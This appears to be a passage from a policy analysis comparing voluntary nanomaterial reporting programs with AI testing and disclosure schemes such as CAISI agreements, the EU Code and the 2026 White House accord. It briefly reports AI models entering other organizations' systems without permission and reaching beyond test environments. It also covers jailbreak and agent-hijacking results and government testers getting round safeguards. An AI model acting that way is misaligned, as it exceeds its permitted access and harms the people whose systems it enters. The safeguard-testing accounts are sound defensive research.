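| Share of nanoscale materials probably on sale that nobody reported | About 90% |
| Companies in the in-depth tier | 4 |

Participation was narrower than the figure of 123 materials suggests. About half the materials came from one company, Strem Chemicals, which sells specialty chemicals to laboratories, and many in the program existed only for research. Participants reported 28 of the 91 chemicals that EPA thought were on sale in nanoscale form, but they described only research uses for 13 of the 28.

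The 90% figure is also rough. No complete list of nanomaterials existed, so EPA compared the submissions with a commercial database of materials and an inventory of consumer products that claimed to contain them. Both sources included foreign products and some unverified claims, so some of the materials counted as missing may not have been on the American market. But they also left out products whose makers did not advertise using nanomaterials. The shortfall was large by any of these measures.

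EPA most needed studies of a material's toxicity and of what happens to it in the environment, but very few submissions included either. Most did describe the material's properties and uses. EPA could not tell whether each participant had reported all of its materials. A company could therefore be listed as a participant while withholding its most worrying product, though there is no evidence that any did so.

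At the program's midpoint, EPA called it successful but acknowledged that "most companies are not inclined to voluntarily test their nanoscale materials". Richard Denison of the Environmental Defense Fund was more critical. More than three years earlier, a varied group of outside advisers had urged EPA to limit the basic tier to six months and prepare mandatory reporting rules at the same time, but EPA did neither.

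The High Production Volume Challenge, which was backed by a threat of compulsory tests, attracted far more participants than the nanomaterials program. The comparison supports theories in which the threat of regulation drives voluntary action, but differences between the industries could also explain the gap. High-volume chemicals were established products, often made by large companies that could share the costs, while nanomaterials were new and many of their makers were start-ups.

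### Were the missing companies riskier?

Company size cannot fully explain who took part in the nanomaterials program. The basic tier included small specialists as well as some of the world's largest chemical companies, among them BASF, Dow and DuPont. None of those three joined the in-depth tier. Its four participants were SouthWest NanoTechnologies, Swan Chemicals, Unidym and Selah Technologies, which worked with carbon nanotubes or carbon nanoparticles. So the companies most able to afford new tests shared existing information but did not volunteer to produce more.

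The nanotube makers may have had less to lose by volunteering. EPA treated carbon nanotubes as new chemicals, which companies must submit for review before selling. It sometimes ordered tests during that review. A company that expected such an order would give up little by offering to do the tests.

Joining could also expose a company to enforcement. EPA reported that the program had helped it identify several companies that should have filed new-chemical notices for their nanotubes or fullerenes, another form of carbon. This gave any other company that had failed to file a reason not to join. Such a company faced a greater legal risk, but its product was not necessarily more dangerous.

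The record cannot show whether the absent companies' materials were more hazardous, because EPA had no toxicity data for most of those materials and little even for the ones that participants reported. A company might have stayed silent because it had bad results, had never run a test, or had never heard of the program. Unraveling, in which buyers treat silence as bad news, therefore had little chance of working. EPA contacted more than 150 companies, which makes ignorance of the program a less likely explanation for silence among them, but not among the companies it never reached.

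The volunteered data led to little direct action. As of January 2009, EPA had not identified any submission that called for steps to prevent an unreasonable risk. EPA's compulsory review of new chemicals had more effect. Since 2005, that review had covered more than 50 nanoscale materials. EPA had required gloves and respirators for workers, limited how companies could use some materials, and restricted releases into the environment.

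### The reporting rule of 2017

Gaps in the voluntary program led EPA to consider mandatory reporting. The agency proposed a rule in 2015 and issued it in January 2017, nine years after the program began. Companies that had made or processed nanoscale materials in the previous three years had until August 2018 to report them. Those planning a new material generally had to report it at least 135 days before starting production.

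The compulsory EPA (2017) rule excused companies from resubmitting anything they had already reported to the voluntary program, so the new work fell on companies that had stayed out or reported only in part. But it also exempted companies with annual sales below $11 million, which meant it often would not cover start-ups that had missed the voluntary program because they were small.

The rule was closer to the program's basic tier than to its in-depth tier. Companies had to report what they knew or could reasonably find out, but they did not have to test anything. A company with no toxicity studies could comply by reporting that it had none. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, such a rule can discourage testing. EPA also said it would presume neither harm nor safety, so a material with no safety data would not automatically face stricter treatment.

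EPA has received far fewer reports than it expected. It had predicted that companies would spend about 40,000 hours a year on the rule after the first year. EPA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Renewal of an Existing ICR Collection* (2024) lowered the estimate to 961 hours, mainly because the agency had received only 27 submissions in three years. By May 2025, EPA had received 90 submissions since the rule began, according to Bergeson and Hutton's *OECD Tour de Table Includes Information on TSCA Developments Regarding Nanomaterials* (2026).

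The 90 reports under the compulsory rule and the 123 materials in the voluntary program cover different things, so the lower figure doesn't show that the mandate achieved less. The rule left out small companies, materials made only for research, and materials that EPA had already reviewed as new chemicals, which by then accounted for almost 300 notices. The low total could mean that many companies are breaking the rule, or that fewer nanomaterials were on the market than EPA believed in 2009. In the second case, the voluntary program had missed less than the 90% estimate implied. EPA would need inspections or sales records to find out which is true, because companies that ignore the rule leave no more data than those that declined to volunteer.

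## Who has joined AI testing and disclosure programs, and who has stayed out?

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have joined all four programs in the table. The other large American developers have each stayed out of at least one, or signed only part of it. It is easier to see who is missing from these programs than from Defra's and EPA's nanomaterial reporting programs, because only a dozen or so companies train the most capable AI models, and neither agency had a full list of the companies that made nanomaterials.

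| Developer | Seoul commitments, from 2024 | EU Code, August 2025 list | CAISI testing agreement | White House accord, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | 2024 | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | 2024 | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | May 2026 | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | May 2026 | No |
| xAI | Yes | One chapter of three | May 2026 | Yes, as part of SpaceX |
| Meta | Yes | Refused | Hoped to sign in June 2026 | Yes |
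| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Not in NIST's announcements | No |
| Mistral (France) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Z.ai (China) | Yes | No | No | No |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek (China) | No | No | No | No |

A developer's absence from one program is a poor predictor of whether it will join the next. Meta refused to sign the EU Code and then helped write the White House accord. Microsoft signed the Code and agreed to government testing but did not join the accord.

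### Testing by the American government

All five developers with CAISI agreements are American. OpenAI and Anthropic have accepted new terms since they first signed, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. NIST says evaluators from other agencies may take part and some of the work can happen in classified settings. A Chinese company could hardly join under those conditions, so its absence doesn't show whether it has something to hide.

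Meta's absence is more informative. *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise* (Reuters, 2026), citing a New York Times report, says the administration emailed Meta to press it to submit its models for review. The article describes Meta as the only major American developer without an agreement, though that depends on who counts as major, since Amazon and Nvidia also train models and NIST's announcements mention neither. Meta replied that it was working through the details and hoped to sign soon. Earlier that month, the government had ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its most advanced models, so Meta had recent evidence that officials would use compulsion.

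A second American program is harder to assess because the government has not published its terms. On June 2, 2026, President Trump ordered a voluntary framework under which developers could offer "covered frontier models" to the government up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. The administration finished the framework by early August but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) says the tests assess whether a model can carry out cyberattacks. The White House had still not released the text in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

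Outsiders therefore cannot tell which models the framework covers or which companies have turned it down. Customers and investors cannot treat a refusal as bad news if they never learn of it, so unraveling cannot work. How models are selected for review also matters. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* notes that computing power is an attractive trigger for review because it is easy to measure. But a developer can keep a training run just under a threshold, or add abilities afterward with methods that need little computing power.

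It is also unclear how free companies are to refuse. Just Security notes that the June order disclaims mandatory licensing, and argues that the administration could not lawfully have imposed it without statutory authority. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. If the Center is right, a developer's participation mostly reflects government pressure and reveals little about how it views its own risks.

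### A request not to share with Britain

For part of 2026, the US government asked companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to give UK AISI new models before release. It reversed that decision in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which relayed a report in the Telegraph. OpenAI, Anthropic and representatives of the administration did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

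When another government has asked firms to stay out of testing, their absence is weak evidence of how hazardous their models are, though a British official who saw fewer models arrive during that period could easily have concluded that developers were becoming more secretive.

### Two pledges with different signatories

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including the Chinese developer Z.ai (then called Zhipu AI), signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish safety frameworks, to define the level of risk they would not accept, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Four more companies joined later, including Nvidia and two other Chinese developers, 01.AI and MiniMax.

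DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign the Seoul commitments, but they and fifteen other companies signed a set of safety commitments that a Chinese industry alliance organized in December 2024. A researcher who looked only at the Seoul list would conclude that DeepSeek and Alibaba had made no safety commitments.

The White House accord has only six signatories. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was its main author and thought of it after talking to the Speaker of the House at a state dinner. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge*, first reported the story. Stan (2026), in *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, adds that Zuckerberg circulated a draft before the White House lunch where the executives agreed to it. Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped gather support. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch, but their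 companies did not sign.

The accord's original text set no penalties or timeline, which may help explain why a company that had refused the EU Code was comfortable with it. But the accord also calls for an outside auditor and a board committee, which would be odd choices for a company that wanted only to look responsible.

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, sets out the dates the signatories have since agreed on. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by the end of January 2027. By the same date, the companies "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance, according to White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.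 The auditors have no deadline for finishing. The pledges remain voluntary, though Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

Three of the six signatories had recently had serious incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got into other organizations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed tests in which models reached beyond the test environment. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that, under the accord, companies should ensure that their models do not do this.

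The incidents are public because the companies disclosed them. A developer that never checked what its models did during tests would have nothing to report and would look safer. The incidents seem to fit the pattern in which firms with poor records join for cover, but incident counts cannot show whether signatories are more hazardous than other developers until every developer looks for incidents and reports them.

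### The EU Code and the cost of refusing it

The EU Code has the clearest consequences for companies that refuse to sign, because it is tied to a law. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers that offer general-purpose models in Europe, and the Code's three chapters explain how to meet them. The transparency and copyright chapters generally apply to developers of general-purpose models. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models, which the Act presumes to pose "systemic risk" if their training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

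The Commission has said that its oversight of developers that sign the Code will focus on whether they follow it. Developers that refuse to sign can expect more requests for information. Since August 2026, the Commission has had the power to fine developers in either group up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the Act.

The Commission's August 2025 list had 26 full signatories. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but many of the rest were small companies with no model near the frontier. The number of signatories is therefore a poor measure of how much of the risk the Code covers. No Chinese developer was on the list.

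Meta refused to sign the Code, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, saying that other parts would harm innovation and that the copyright provisions were an overreach. If xAI had mainly wanted to hide dangerous abilities, it would have been more likely to refuse the safety and security chapter. Its choice suggests that a company may stay out of a program for reasons that have little to do with safety, such as the risk of copyright lawsuits.

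The Code resembles the regulatory default described earlier, in which firms that stay out face closer scrutiny. Meta must comply with the Act anyway, so European regulation still covers the risk from its models, but the Commission has to do more work to find out how Meta manages that risk.

### Assessors inside two companies

Only Anthropic and OpenAI are known to have outside safety assessors working inside the company. Anthropic cannot veto reports by the METR team working there, but it can require narrow redactions. In November 2026, OpenAI announced similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. All four work within an agreed scope and publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

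These arrangements require more of a developer than any pledge does, and the two companies that were first to accept government testing have joined them. That fits the prediction that demanding programs attract developers that already invest in safety. But both companies have also worked with outside evaluators for years, so they may have joined simply because letting evaluators in is easier for them than for a company starting from nothing.

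### Joining with some models and not others

The table treats each developer as a single unit, but a developer can join a program and still choose which models to submit. Suppose a company has three models with hazards of 1, 2 and 6, and lets testers see only the first two. It counts as a member and has submitted two-thirds of its models, but those two account for only a third of the total hazard.

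Most of the American programs leave room for this. The 2024 agreements gave CAISI access to "major new models", but NIST did not say in its announcement who decides which models are major. NIST reports more than 40 evaluations in total but does not break them down by company or say what each company held back. Some evaluations covered advanced, unreleased models, so CAISI's access is not limited to products about to go on sale. Still, the public cannot tell which internal models CAISI has never seen.

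There is no public evidence that a member has kept a particularly dangerous model from CAISI. Such evidence would be hard to get without a list of every model each developer had trained. By contrast, the Toxics Release Inventory required a report for each plant, which is how researchers discovered that many plants owned by companies in the 33/50 program had made no commitment of their own.

### xAI as a late joiner

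xAI joined government testing almost two years after OpenAI and Anthropic. It was not late to everything, since it signed the Seoul commitments at the start. In July 2025, it released a model called Grok 4 without a safety report, which drew public criticism from researchers at rival companies, and it published a model card the following month. As of April 2026, it was the only major frontier developer outside the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which developers coordinate on risk, according to Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*. NIST announced xAI's agreement with CAISI on May 5.

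If the most careful developers join first, each new member is riskier than the last, and adding it covers a larger share of the total hazard. By that reasoning, signing up xAI did more for the public than signing up another company like Anthropic would have. But late joiners can also be the least committed. Electric utilities that joined the Climate Challenge program late tended to cooperate only symbolically.

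The timing suggests that xAI was responding to government pressure. Axios noted that CAISI announced the agreement one day after reports that the administration was considering closer oversight of AI, including clearance of new models before release. Google DeepMind and Microsoft signed at the same time, so a cause common to all three companies, such as the threat of regulation or an invitation from CAISI, explains the date better than any change in xAI's own safety.

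A company may also find it easier to show a model to the government than to discuss it with competitors. That would explain why it might accept confidential tests but stay out of an industry body, though xAI has not given this as its reason. Similarly, developers in Ding's model use a private channel when a public warning would help their rivals.

### Do members score better?

Two independent projects score developers whether or not they have joined a program, so they offer a rough test of the selection effect.

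The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger AI regulation, publishes an *AI Safety Index*. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of outside experts graded eight developers on 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks, current harms and governance. The *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, awards one point for each of 100 kinds of information a company makes public. Its 2025 edition covered 13 companies.

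| Developer | AI Safety Index, December 2025 | Transparency Index, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 46 |
| OpenAI | C+ | 35 |
| Google | C | 41 |
| xAI | D | 14 |
| Meta | D | 31 |
| DeepSeek | D | 32 |
| Z.ai | D | Not scored |
| Alibaba | D− | 26 |

The safety grades support the view that careful developers join first. When the grades were issued, only Anthropic and OpenAI had CAISI agreements, and they shared the highest grade. Google had the next-highest grade and joined five months later. xAI is the exception. It joined at the same time as Google, but its grade was no better than Meta's or DeepSeek's.

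The transparency scores show no such pattern for CAISI. Anthropic and OpenAI averaged 40.5, and the other eleven companies averaged 40.7. The scores do differ by EU Code status. The seven companies that had signed the Code in full averaged 49, and the other six averaged 31. The gap remains if we exclude IBM, a full signatory that scored 95, and AI21 Labs, a non-signatory that scored 66. The averages are then 42 and 23. But Mistral, also a full signatory, scored 18, well below Meta.

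Neither index is a substitute for a pollution register. The *AI Safety Index* gives credit for outside testing and for cooperation with voluntary reporting schemes, including the institute's own survey, so members score better partly because they are members. Its indicators of current harms are more useful for this purpose because some come from benchmark tests that outsiders can run without permission. The *Transparency Index* measures what a company publishes, not how safe its models are, so a company could score well by fully describing a dangerous model. Companies could submit information to the index, and the researchers gathered it for those that did not.

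The samples are also small, with eight companies in one index and thirteen in the other. A single change of grade or membership can alter the overall pattern, and no statistical method could reliably separate membership from the other differences between these companies.

### Foreign, smaller or open-weight?

Developers outside the programs differ from members in ways that could explain their scores. DeepSeek and Alibaba are Chinese, release open-weight models, and have less reason to seek the approval of American or European officials.

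Nationality explains more about who joins and who scores badly than size or open weights alone. Every company with a CAISI agreement is American, and no Chinese developer was on the EU's list of signatories. There are exceptions, since the Chinese developer Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments and Meta, an American company, did not sign the EU Code. IBM and Mistral both release open-weight models and signed the Code, but IBM had the highest transparency score and Mistral scored poorly. Writer, a fairly small American company, signed and scored 72, while the much larger xAI scored 14.

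The best evidence on how non-members' models behave comes from CAISI, which can download open-weight models and test them without asking the developer. In September 2025, it published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models, which it ran on its own servers and compared with models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

DeepSeek's models were much less secure than the American ones in CAISI's tests. When evaluators used a common jailbreaking technique, a way of wording requests to get around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were also, on average, twelve times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task.

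These results are consistent with non-members being less careful, but the comparison cannot separate the effect of membership from that of nationality. All the American models came from companies that had agreed to CAISI testing, and all the others came from a Chinese company that had not. A fairer test would add an American developer without an agreement, such as Meta, and a foreign developer with one, though no foreign developer has one yet. CAISI's comparison did include gpt-oss, an open-weight model family from OpenAI, so open weights are less likely to explain the whole gap.

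CAISI also has an interest in the result. It is an American agency, and the government had asked it to assess Chinese models as part of a policy to promote American AI. Other researchers can check the behavior it measured, since anyone can download the same models, but officials chose which models to compare and which results to emphasize.

A model's hazard also depends on its capability and reach. In the same evaluation, DeepSeek's models were less capable than the American ones, particularly at cybersecurity and software engineering. A weaker model that complies with nearly every malicious request may do less damage than a stronger one that occasionally complies, and the incidents that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed involved some of the most capable models. But a developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Nobody has combined capability, safeguards and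 reach into a measure that would show whether most of the risk lies inside or outside the programs.

### Deployers

Companies that build products on AI models publish much less about safety than the developers of those models. The *AI Agent Index*, a project by researchers at Cambridge, MIT and other universities, examined 30 prominent AI agents at the end of 2025. Agents are systems that carry out tasks, such as browsing the web or writing software, with limited supervision. The researchers found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, and none from outside tests for 23.

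Thirteen of the agents worked with especially little supervision. Developers had published safety tests of the agent itself for only four of those, all from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the three companies that joined every program in the table above. None of the four came from a company that had built an agent on someone else's model, although most agents in the index depended on a model from one of those three developers.

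This matters because a test of the underlying model doesn't cover everything an agent can do. A model that has passed its tests may become dangerous when a deployer gives it access to a company's email and payment systems. The deployer knows what access it has granted, but the developer may not.

An earlier edition, which covered 67 agents, found that fewer than a tenth reported outside safety tests. In the 2025 edition, seven of 30 did, but the higher share may not reflect an improvement, because that edition concentrated on more prominent products, whose makers have more to gain from publishing. Makers of lesser-known agents probably disclose less than either figure suggests. The index also counts only what companies publish, so some that published no results may have run thorough tests.

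Governments have invited a few deployers to have their AI systems tested. In 2025, Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, which a government agency set up, paired 17 organizations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing companies in its Global AI Assurance Pilot. The participants included a hospital and a bank, and the foundation published case studies of how they tested their systems. The pilot showed that deployers can arrange useful tests of their own products without retesting the underlying model.

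It could not show whether those 17 were typical. An organization that volunteers to let outsiders examine its product, and agrees to a published account, is probably more confident than most, and it can choose which product to offer. Nobody has tested a comparable group of deployers that did not volunteer. Researchers can at least name the AI developers that stayed out and download some of their models, but most deployers appear on no list, and outsiders often cannot tell which model a product uses.

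## Has joining changed what AI companies do?

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, the first major promises that leading developers had made to a government. Among other things, they agreed to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks and protect their models from theft. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The White House did not set up a way to monitor whether the companies kept their commitments.

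### Scoring the White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company tested its own models for dangerous behavior. They scored each of the 16 companies only on what it had published itself by the end of 2024, ignoring leaks and press reports. Two researchers scored every question separately and agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

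The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff.

All 16 companies published something about what their models could do, which also helps market the models. Only seven documented internal testing for dangerous behavior, and five published the results of safety evaluations.

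Companies did worst at showing how they protected model weights, the trained parameters that a thief would need to run a model. Wang and colleagues give the average score as 17% in their abstract but 23% in their results. The figures differ because of Palantir, a software company. It is listed among eleven companies that scored zero, but the detailed table gives it full marks. Either way, most companies published no evidence that they protected their weights.

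The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, while the eight that signed in September 2023 averaged 45%. Members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. These two comparisons largely overlap, because the first seven signers were the forum's six members plus Inflection. Inflection scored 37%, below the September signers' average, so signing early may matter less than the other things forum members have in common.

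Joining other voluntary programs also earned companies points directly. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, and they got it for signing testing agreements with what is now CAISI. Most of the companies that got the point for sharing information about risks got it for belonging to the forum. But the gap between forum members and the rest is about ten points out of 30, so these one or two points explain little of it.

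### Scores without a baseline

A company can score well even if it changed little or nothing after signing. Suppose one company already did 24 of the 30 things before it signed and now does 25, while another went from 3 to 12. The first scores 83% and the second 40%, but signing may have changed the second far more.

Wang and colleagues had no scores from before July 2023 and scored only companies that had signed. So they could make neither of the comparisons that researchers studying Responsible Care used to separate selection from the effect of joining. They suspect that the first signers' business practices already fit the commitments better than later signers' did, which would make the gap between the two groups a result of selection.

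The scores also give companies no credit for work they don't disclose. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, so a company could keep the other seven and get no points for them. This matters most for security, because describing defenses in detail may help an attacker. Some companies also earned points on questions that didn't apply to them. Four questions concerned ways to identify AI-generated images and sound, and companies whose AI produced neither got all four points, which added 13 percentage points to their scores.

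Companies' own claims don't reliably show whether they have kept their commitments. Salesforce said it had met the commitment to reward outsiders for reporting flaws but did not say whether its reward scheme covered AI systems. Meta said it had shared information with others by publishing material about its models, but Wang and colleagues had already counted that material under public reporting.

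### The frameworks promised in Seoul

It is easier to check whether companies kept their Seoul commitments of May 2024, because each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the 20 eventual signatories, including all three Chinese companies, had not published one by November 2025. Mistral was another of the eight.

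The pledge cannot explain all twelve frameworks that did appear. Anthropic (2026) notes that it published its policy in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones within a few months.

The pledge probably did affect some of the others. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* lists Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 among those that released frameworks around the Paris summit. It is unlikely that all five chose that time by chance. The deadline seems to have influenced when they published, and perhaps whether they published.

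Signing made no visible difference among Chinese companies. None of the three that signed had published a framework, and neither had DeepSeek or Alibaba, which did not sign.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic (34%) and OpenAI (33%) scored highest, and the Canadian company Cohere (8%) scored lowest. G42 came third with 24%, but the graders' organization, SaferAI, had helped G42 write its framework.

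Most companies could promise much more by copying their competitors. A company that adopted the best existing provision on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The graders deliberately set a demanding standard, and some of the methods needed to meet it may not exist yet.

All twelve companies had agreed in Seoul to define unacceptable risk, but none scored as high as 25% for defining it in terms outsiders could check. Many frameworks use words such as "severe" without defining them, and in most, the company "may consider" a pause but does not commit to one.

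Stelling and colleagues graded only what companies promised in their frameworks, so a careful company that writes little could score below a careless one that writes well. A company may also break its written promises. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card, breaking the promise in its framework to share test results.

### Policies that companies rewrote

A company can also avoid breaking a commitment by revising it. Stelling and colleagues tracked revisions to two companies' frameworks and found that both companies had weakened some commitments without a clear justification.

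xAI's February 2025 draft committed it to having outside experts test its safeguards. The final version, published in August, said only that xAI "may" give outside testers fuller versions of its publications. The draft had also set specific thresholds for dangerous abilities, which xAI removed from the final version. In between, it had released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of cyberattack skills.

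In the third version of its framework, Google DeepMind removed some numerical benchmarks and the names of the internal councils that review risk. It also allowed itself, when deciding whether to release a model, to consider how much risk the model would add to what competitors' models already pose.

A company may weaken its wording without weakening its practice. It may find that it set its first threshold in the wrong place, or it may simplify a document while improving its tests. But if the company gives no reason for the change, outsiders cannot tell whether its practice has weakened.

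Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and gave its reasons. The old policy required stronger safeguards at each new level of dangerous ability, and Anthropic had committed not to train or release a model without adequate ones. Williams and Freund describe the changes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The new version no longer implies that Anthropic will pause if it cannot keep risks acceptably low. Defenses strong enough to stop state-backed thieves from stealing a model became an industry-wide recommendation. Anthropic kept all its existing protections and promised a public report on its models' risks every three to six months. It also published a list of safety goals, which it described as non-binding.

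Anthropic argued that some of its old promises made sense only if competitors made them too, because if it paused alone, less careful developers could take the lead. It had also found it hard to tell when a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but slower, more thorough studies did not clearly show that the risk was high. Anthropic added that some of the security needed at higher levels might be impossible without help from governments, which had been slow to act.

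Williams and Freund mention another problem with the old policy. Crossing a threshold would have required costly safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare that it had crossed one. The firms Polinsky and Shavell describe are similarly reluctant to run tests, because they would have to publish any bad results.

The promise to pause had always had an exception. A footnote in the old policy allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones. In the first version, this exception applied only in an extreme emergency.

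Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a first-person defense of the rewrite, replies that critics should judge each change on its merits instead of treating change itself as bad. Williams and Freund reacted negatively to the new policy at first but came to see it more favorably, mainly because it requires more openness. They still worry that other companies, many of which modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's, will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own and offer nothing in return.

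Anthropic's policy seems to have changed the company's behavior for a time. Anthropic says the need to comply pushed it to develop better filters for material that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and that it put the stronger safeguards into effect in May 2025 at a reasonable cost. It then gave up its implied promise to pause, before it reached the levels at which keeping that promise might have been very expensive. This is consistent with a pledge that changes behavior while keeping it is only moderately expensive. But the evidence comes from Anthropic, which might have built the filters anyway.

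Anthropic's new policy resembles the conditional promises in Han and colleagues' simulation, in which developers work safely with rivals that promise the same. The company will adopt some stronger protections only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. It has kept revising the policy, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July.

### Weaknesses that government testers found

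The best evidence that joining a program changes behavior comes from individual tests. When a developer fixes a flaw within days of a tester's report, the report very likely prompted the fix.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) reports that in July 2025 CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use a computer on a person's behalf, and found two previously unknown security weaknesses. CAISI at first thought attackers could not exploit them, but later showed that a skilled attacker could. OpenAI fixed both within one business day of receiving the report.

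UK AISI worked with OpenAI for longer. From May 2025, it tested the safeguards meant to stop people from using ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 to cause biological harm. After each round, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards and the institute tested them again. UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports, which led to changes in the products, how OpenAI enforced its rules, and the training of its monitoring systems. By OpenAI's account, UK AISI judged that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Toward the end, its testers needed more sophisticated methods to get around the safeguards, and their attempts set off many more warnings. These repeated tests by the same team are the closest thing in the public record to a before-and-after measurement.

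Both institutes also tested early versions of Anthropic's safeguards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says the institutes found weaknesses both before and after release. After one finding, Anthropic redesigned its safeguards to resist a whole class of similar attacks.

A later case was less conclusive. UK AISI's experts found a way around the safeguards against cyber misuse in OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and it worked on every malicious request that OpenAI had supplied for the test. OpenAI updated the safeguards in response, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking whether the final version worked, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

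### Would the companies have found the weaknesses themselves?

Government testing made very little difference if the developer would have found the same flaw a week later, but it may have prevented serious harm if an attacker would have found it first.

The companies had already searched hard for flaws themselves. OpenAI says that it tested its safeguards against biological misuse for more than 5,000 hours in three campaigns. It had also recruited 16 researchers with relevant doctorates, who made 110 attempts to get around the safeguards in ChatGPT Agent. VentureBeat's *OpenAI's red team plan* reports that 16 of those attempts exceeded OpenAI's internal risk limits and that engineers fixed the problems before launch. OpenAI could therefore find serious flaws without a government's help, but CAISI found two new ones in the released product, which suggests that the company's own checks had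 missed them.

OpenAI says outside review "helps us spot issues we might otherwise miss". Government testers can also draw on intelligence and national security expertise that few companies have.

The GPT-5.5 case can support either view. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that UK AISI needed only six hours to develop its method. OpenAI's staff could presumably have found it with similar effort, but the model still had the flaw when it reached the institute.

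The fixes may have prevented less harm than one would expect from their number. OpenAI made flaws easier for UK AISI to find by giving it versions of its models without some of their usual restrictions, letting it see the reasoning of the monitoring systems, and switching off the system that bans suspicious users. An ordinary attacker would have had none of these advantages and might never have found some of the flaws.

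OpenAI and Anthropic also chose which examples to publish, and they had little reason to describe a weakness they had decided not to fix. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that the institute helps both companies find and repair flaws, but only a few of CAISI's results are public. Nobody outside the programs can calculate how often a finding led to a fix.

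All these fixes came from the two developers that already had the highest safety grades. Testing can evidently improve a careful company's products, but the published cases don't show whether a less careful company would respond as quickly.

### Did pledges lead to laws or delay them?

A pledge that changes little at first may still affect later rules. Wildeford describes a common path in which a few companies adopt a practice, it spreads through the industry, and regulators eventually make it compulsory, as happened in aviation safety. Courts can also use industry practice to decide whether a company was negligent, so a promise that most developers keep could put legal pressure on those that never made it.

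California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU Code all now call for frontier developers to write safety frameworks. Anthropic says the principles behind policies like its own helped inform all three, and Williams and Freund also describe the frameworks as a foundation for these rules. Stelling and colleagues note that under SB 53, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework. This makes the company's promises legally enforceable, which also gives it a reason to promise less.

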